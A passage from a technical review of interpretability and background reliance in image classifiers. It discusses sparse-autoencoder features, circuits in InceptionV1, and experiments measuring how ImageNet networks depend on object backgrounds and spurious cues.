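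Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people could predict where sparse-autoencoder features respond. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a supervised vision transformer and 71 for DINOv2, so people can learn what many of these features respond to. But participants who described features in words were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of those features agreed least, so a researcher's impression that a feature has an obvious meaning is weak evidence that it does.

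Both studies used transformers, so they provide little evidence about the quality of features in a ResNet or ConvNeXt. A more basic problem is that methods of this kind always return a vocabulary. K-means produced visual words from SIFT descriptors without any network. Hesse and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. To show that a classifier uses the recovered words, researchers would have to remove them and measure the effect on each class, as Melander and colleagues did with groups of units. Gorton and Bozoukov did not run this test.

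### A car detector's internal layout

A visual word can be a direction, which combines many units, instead of a single unit. A bag of these words still ignores where each one appears in the image. However, a word can itself depend on how parts are arranged, because a filter has separate weights for each position in its window. Those weights can show which arrangement the filter responds to.

Olah and colleagues traced these weights for a car detector in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. It combines window detectors at the top of the filter's window with wheel detectors at the bottom. A simplified version with invented weights shows the effect:

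| Earlier unit | Weight in upper half | Weight in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Car windows | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

If the filter's constant is −1 and both earlier units have an activation of 1, windows above wheels give 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Wheels above windows give −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the network replaces with zero. A filter with a weight of +2 everywhere would give 3 in both cases, so it would itself be a small bag of words.

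A classifier that sums the car detector's activations over all positions ignores where the car is relative to trees and road signs, but it still depends on the windows being above the wheels. A network can therefore ignore how large parts are arranged and still use the arrangement within each part, as the shuffling experiments suggest ResNet-50 does.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues traced a more elaborate circuit, for dog heads, across four layers of the same network. In three of those layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other. Some of these units combine a head with a neck and respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Other units combine the two sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

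The circuit uses the arrangement of features to detect the head, then discards the direction it faces. Olah and colleagues remark that the network could have used a much simpler method, detecting eyes, fur and snout in any order. Someone who tested only the final unit would find that it detects dog heads in many poses, and might think it detects an unordered collection of features. However, parts of the head also influence the later units through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, so the circuit is not entirely different from a bag of visual words.

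Bozoukov's autoencoders provide some independent support from the same network. They recovered features for animals facing left and animals facing right, which both feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer. That feature feeds others for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. If a face raises the response to legs, the two parts are not the separate pieces of evidence that a linear bag of parts requires. Some features responded only to animals on one side of the picture, so their totals could preserve location after pooling.

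These circuits are a few selected cases, so they don't show how many units depend on layout. A fur detector, for instance, could work without it. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but they describe their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal, and it covers only simple features. They had not yet tested the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. For many units, the weights they show combine two successive layers and ignore the step between them that replaces negative values with zero.

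In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no unit that detects cars as cleanly. The network spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a way to save units, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. A search for single-unit car detectors could therefore succeed in one layer and fail in the next, even though the later layer still distinguishes cars from dogs.

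## Separating objects from their backgrounds

The features that Olah and colleagues traced belong to dogs and cars, but a network could just as well learn features of the lawn under the dog or the road under the car. Photographs of the same class often have similar surroundings, and an ordinary label doesn't indicate which pixels show the object. To find out how much a network's decision depends on the surroundings, researchers have removed objects from photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and covered either the object or the background with noise.

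### Three kinds of reliance

A background can be enough for a network to predict the right label without the object, it can add to the evidence from a visible object, or it can outweigh that evidence. A hypothetical linear bag-of-visual-words model with two classes shows how these cases differ.

| Content of the picture | Evidence for "ship" | Evidence for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 6 | 0 |
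| Truck | 0 | 6 |
| Sea | 4 | 0 |

An image of empty sea scores 4 for "ship" and 0 for "truck", so the network labels it "ship". A ship at sea scores 10 for "ship", with 4 points from the water and 6 from the ship, which would have been enough without the water. A truck pasted onto the sea scores 6 for "truck" and 4 for "ship", so the network still labels it "truck". The sea would change that label only if it added more than 6 points to "ship". A network can therefore label empty water "ship" and still recognise a truck pasted onto it.

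In this bag, the sea is a visual word that isn't part of the ship, so none of the three kinds of reliance conflicts with order invariance.

In a network that ends with pooling, summing the class activation map separately over the object and the background would not reliably measure the background's share of the class score. Karjauv's tests showed that positions outside the object can carry information about it. Changing the image itself avoids this problem but creates others.

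### Backgrounds without objects

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained separate copies of AlexNet on whole ImageNet photographs, on objects cropped to their bounding boxes, and on backgrounds with the boxes blacked out. They tested each copy on all three kinds of picture. The table gives top-1 accuracy over 1,000 classes.

| Trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
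|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

The 14.4% shows how much a network can learn from backgrounds alone. The ordinary AlexNet, trained on whole photographs, recognised only 3.8% of the same backgrounds. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but the gap between the two networks suggests that ordinary training leaves much of the information in backgrounds unused. The black boxes were also unfamiliar to the ordinary AlexNet, which probably lowered its score.

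Zhu and colleagues also looked at the patches that most strongly activated units in the last convolutional layer. The network trained on objects had units for a dog's face and the front of a shop. The network trained on backgrounds had units for things like outdoor scenery, which is common to images of jetties, viaducts and space shuttles, so its vocabulary was evidently less specific to single classes.

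On a version of the task with 127 broader classes, the background network was right 41.7% of the time and people 18.4%. When objects were shown, people scored 81.3% and a network 75.3%. The background comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the network had trained on 289,031 blacked-out photographs.

A blacked-out box also reveals the size and proportions of the missing object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this helps a network sort pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. A network trained only on objects against black still correctly classified about 23% of the pictures in which a black box hid the object, compared with 11% for guessing.

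Researchers hid the object in each picture by filling the box around it with copies of a strip from the surrounding background. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified roughly 40% to 50% of pictures correctly. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified only 12% to 21% of the filled backgrounds correctly. So in this test, the background alone was seldom enough for the networks people actually use.

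A more recent test points to a larger role for background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps using a neural network. Six representative classifiers, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average. Of the 35 classifiers tested, ConvNeXt and the BEiT family of transformers did best, with the correct class among their top five guesses for up to about 40% of the pictures. About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

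Some of that accuracy may come from the painting. Xiao and colleagues had avoided neural networks for this step because a network may have learned, for instance, to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues repeated the painting when necessary and kept only backgrounds that passed a visual check. This should remove visible remains of the object, but perhaps not subtler clues.

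### Backgrounds behind a visible object

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of the background while the object is present by cutting out objects and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set, the new background came from a picture of the same class, and in another from a random class. Both sets have the same rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them should come mostly from the content of the background. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. They found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of the ImageNet networks' advantage.

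The control is important because pasting itself lowers accuracy considerably. Accuracy of the ImageNet networks fell by 11 to 21 points when an object was moved from its own photograph to a background of the right class. Anyone who compared the original photographs directly with objects on random backgrounds would have attributed this entire drop to context.

The difference between matching and random backgrounds still combines two effects. A matching background may add evidence for the right class, and a random one may add evidence for a wrong class. The same problem affects the finding that about 35% of pictures "require" the background. This figure counts pictures that the network classified correctly in their original form but misclassified when the object was on a random background. The network may have failed in some cases because it needed the original background, and in others because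 the new background added evidence for a wrong class or because cutting out the object damaged it.

A neutral background removes the misleading evidence. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on black, white or random noise, the six classifiers lost about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The three backgrounds gave similar results, so the loss doesn't depend on one particular colour. The loss from missing context alone is probably smaller, because the objects had still been cut out and plain backgrounds are unusual in photographs.

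Noise avoids cutting altogether. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes and added random noise either to the object or to everything else. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ its accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, their measure is

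$$\frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The measure is positive if noise on the object does more harm. Its denominator is the largest difference in accuracy possible for a network with the same average accuracy. For example, accuracies of 80% and 50% average 65%, so the measure is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but this depended strongly on the class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm. Moayeri and colleagues looked for photographs in which the most important regions lay outside the object. These regions showed water and coasts for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes depended more on backgrounds than standard ResNets did. This matters for the unit studies below, which use such networks.

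The measure is better for comparing networks than for estimating how much evidence comes from the background. Noise next to a bird also enters the receptive fields of units that respond to the bird, so it could lower accuracy even in a network that doesn't use branches as evidence.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and Moayeri (2022) sorted unedited photographs of each class by the activation of units that respond to background cues, and compared accuracy between the photographs with the strongest cues and those with the weakest. Much the same classes had large accuracy gaps across 89 networks, which suggests that the gaps come largely from the training photographs and not from any one network's design. However, according to *Corner Cases* (2025), background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger when the object is small, so a comparison of unedited photographs partly compares objects of different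 sizes.

### Sorting units into object and background

The units with the most influence on a class can themselves respond to the object or to its surroundings. This is the distinction that Singla and Feizi asked online workers to draw for the five leading units of each class in their adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each pair of class and unit, five workers saw:

- the five pictures assigned to the class that activated the unit most;
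- heatmaps of where the unit responded in them;
- versions of the pictures altered to activate the unit more strongly, which help when a heatmap covers two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it.

The unit counted as a "core" feature of the class if most of the five thought it responded to the labelled object, and as "spurious" otherwise.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this from 232 classes to all 1,000. Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious. For 357 classes, at least one of the five units was spurious, and for 15, all five were.

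This supports Zhou and colleagues on one point, since seven out of eight leading units respond to the labelled object. But "core" is broader than "part detector", because a unit for fur or for the whole animal would also count as core. Looking only at the five leading units may also understate the role of context, because in the original 232 classes, spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, and the other 2,043 units were not labelled.

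Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to add noise to the regions where these units responded, and tested other networks on the noisy images. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the original pictures of drakes correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, noise on core and spurious regions lowered the accuracy of two ResNets and two EfficientNets by similar amounts.

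That average seems to conflict with the small share of spurious units. The choice of pictures probably explains part of the difference, because for each unit the noise test used the 65 pictures of a class that activated it most. The spurious results therefore come from pictures with unusually strong background cues, and the water may matter much less in a typical picture of a drake.

### Backgrounds that override the object

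In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that units found this way may not be enough on their own to make the network predict a class. They also question examining units one at a time. In the network used by Singla and Feizi, the five leading units for "hummingbird" respond to similar things, and none of them revealed that the network also uses bird feeders.

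Neuhaus and colleagues searched for combinations of units instead. For each training picture of a class, they multiplied every unit's activation by its weight for the class. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which these contributions vary most from picture to picture. The logit is exactly the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant,

$$S_c = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l,$$

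so each component behaves like a word in a linear bag. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training pictures. People checked the leading components of all 1,000 classes and marked 322 of them, in 233 classes, as spurious.

The researchers then collected real photographs that showed the cue but not the object. Several classifiers, including a ConvNeXt, labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them and were still labelled "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. In these photographs, the background outweighed an object that the network was trained to recognise.

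A wider test used 100 cues, with 75 photographs of each cue without the object. The score is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability for a photograph with the object than for one with only the cue. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

| Network | Score | Score after removing the components |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 |
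| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 0.910 | 0.913 |

A modern convolutional network is therefore less easily misled, but ConvNeXt-L still ranks the wrong photograph higher in about one pair in five. The larger ImageNet has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which may be why training on it helps. These scores don't show how often cues mislead a network in practice, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled.

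The last column shows whether the classifier uses the words the method found. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit. In the ResNet-50, this removed much of the reliance on spurious cues and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. For ConvNeXt-L, they had to look for matching combinations of its own units, and subtracting these had little effect, so most of its reliance on the cues must come from something other than those combinations.

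Pasting objects onto different backgrounds allows a more systematic search for backgrounds that mislead the network. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one of the many backgrounds misleads the network. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of objects from other classes.

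Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that reduce one set of classifiers' accuracy also reduce another's. The experiment used eight kinds of object, eight kinds of background and 40 classifiers, some of them convolutional. Li used half the classifiers to find the assignment of backgrounds to objects on which they were least accurate. It put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, the other half averaged 43.7% accuracy with this assignment, compared with 50.3% with random assignments.

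To control for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted each object back onto its original background. The result includes only the 14 classifiers whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by at most eight in this control.

For the cut-out airplanes, accuracy in the half used to choose the assignment was 4 points lower on clouds than on plain grey, 44 points lower on grass and 51 points lower on buildings. No combination of object and background was reliably more than one point better than grey, so in this experiment backgrounds mattered because the wrong ones lowered accuracy. Buildings are not an unusual setting for airplanes, since they appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection, but their windows and straight edges may supply a lot of evidence for other classes.

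Bersch and colleagues measured how the harm grows with the mismatch. They defined the distance between two classes $i$ and $j$ by comparing the lists of weights that lead to them in a network's final layer,

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w^i \cdot w^j}{\lVert w^i\rVert\,\lVert w^j\rVert},$$

and averaged this over ten networks after putting the distances on a common scale. They then pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds whose original objects belonged to closer or more distant classes, which gave 953,862 pictures. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 classifiers, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant classes. The average drop was 14.5 points, and 9.9 after they allowed for the size and placement of the objects and for the difficulty of particular objects and backgrounds. Allowing for visible edges around the objects made almost no further difference.

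A linear bag could produce this decline without any special interaction between object and background. If $F_{\text{bg}}$ is the list of pooled activations that the background contributes, it adds $w^c \cdot F_{\text{bg}}$ to the logit of the object's class $c$. This sum will tend to be larger when the background is typical of a class with similar weights. But such a background also raises the logits of the classes that compete most closely with $c$, so accuracy can move in either direction. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues could not explain these exceptions, which were more common for indoor and other human settings than for nature. Testing additivity would require comparing logits for the object alone, the background alone and both together, whereas these experiments compare accuracies.

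### Objects and scenes

Whether a feature belongs to the object or the background depends on the label. Singla and colleagues found a unit, apparently for mountains, that is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". Mountains count as background for "Alpine ibex" only because that label names an animal rather than a landscape. The unit responds to the same pattern in each case, and the network uses it in the same way, as evidence with a weight for each class.

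In scene recognition, the label describes the whole picture, so no part of it is background. The evidence about backgrounds therefore applies to what Zhou and colleagues wrote about the Lakeland terrier but not to what they wrote about the living room, where sofas and tables are parts of the scene. One can still ask whether a network depends on the furniture or on the walls and floor, but all of these belong to the room.

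Some ImageNet classes fall between objects and scenes. Neuhaus and colleagues treat an American flag as a spurious cue for "flagpole" and a storefront as one for "bookshop", though a storefront is arguably part of a shop. When they removed the spurious components from their ResNet-50, some of the new errors came from classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping had often cut the object out of the test picture. Only the gymnasium or ice rink was then left as evidence, so a network that gave the expected label was in effect recognising a scene.
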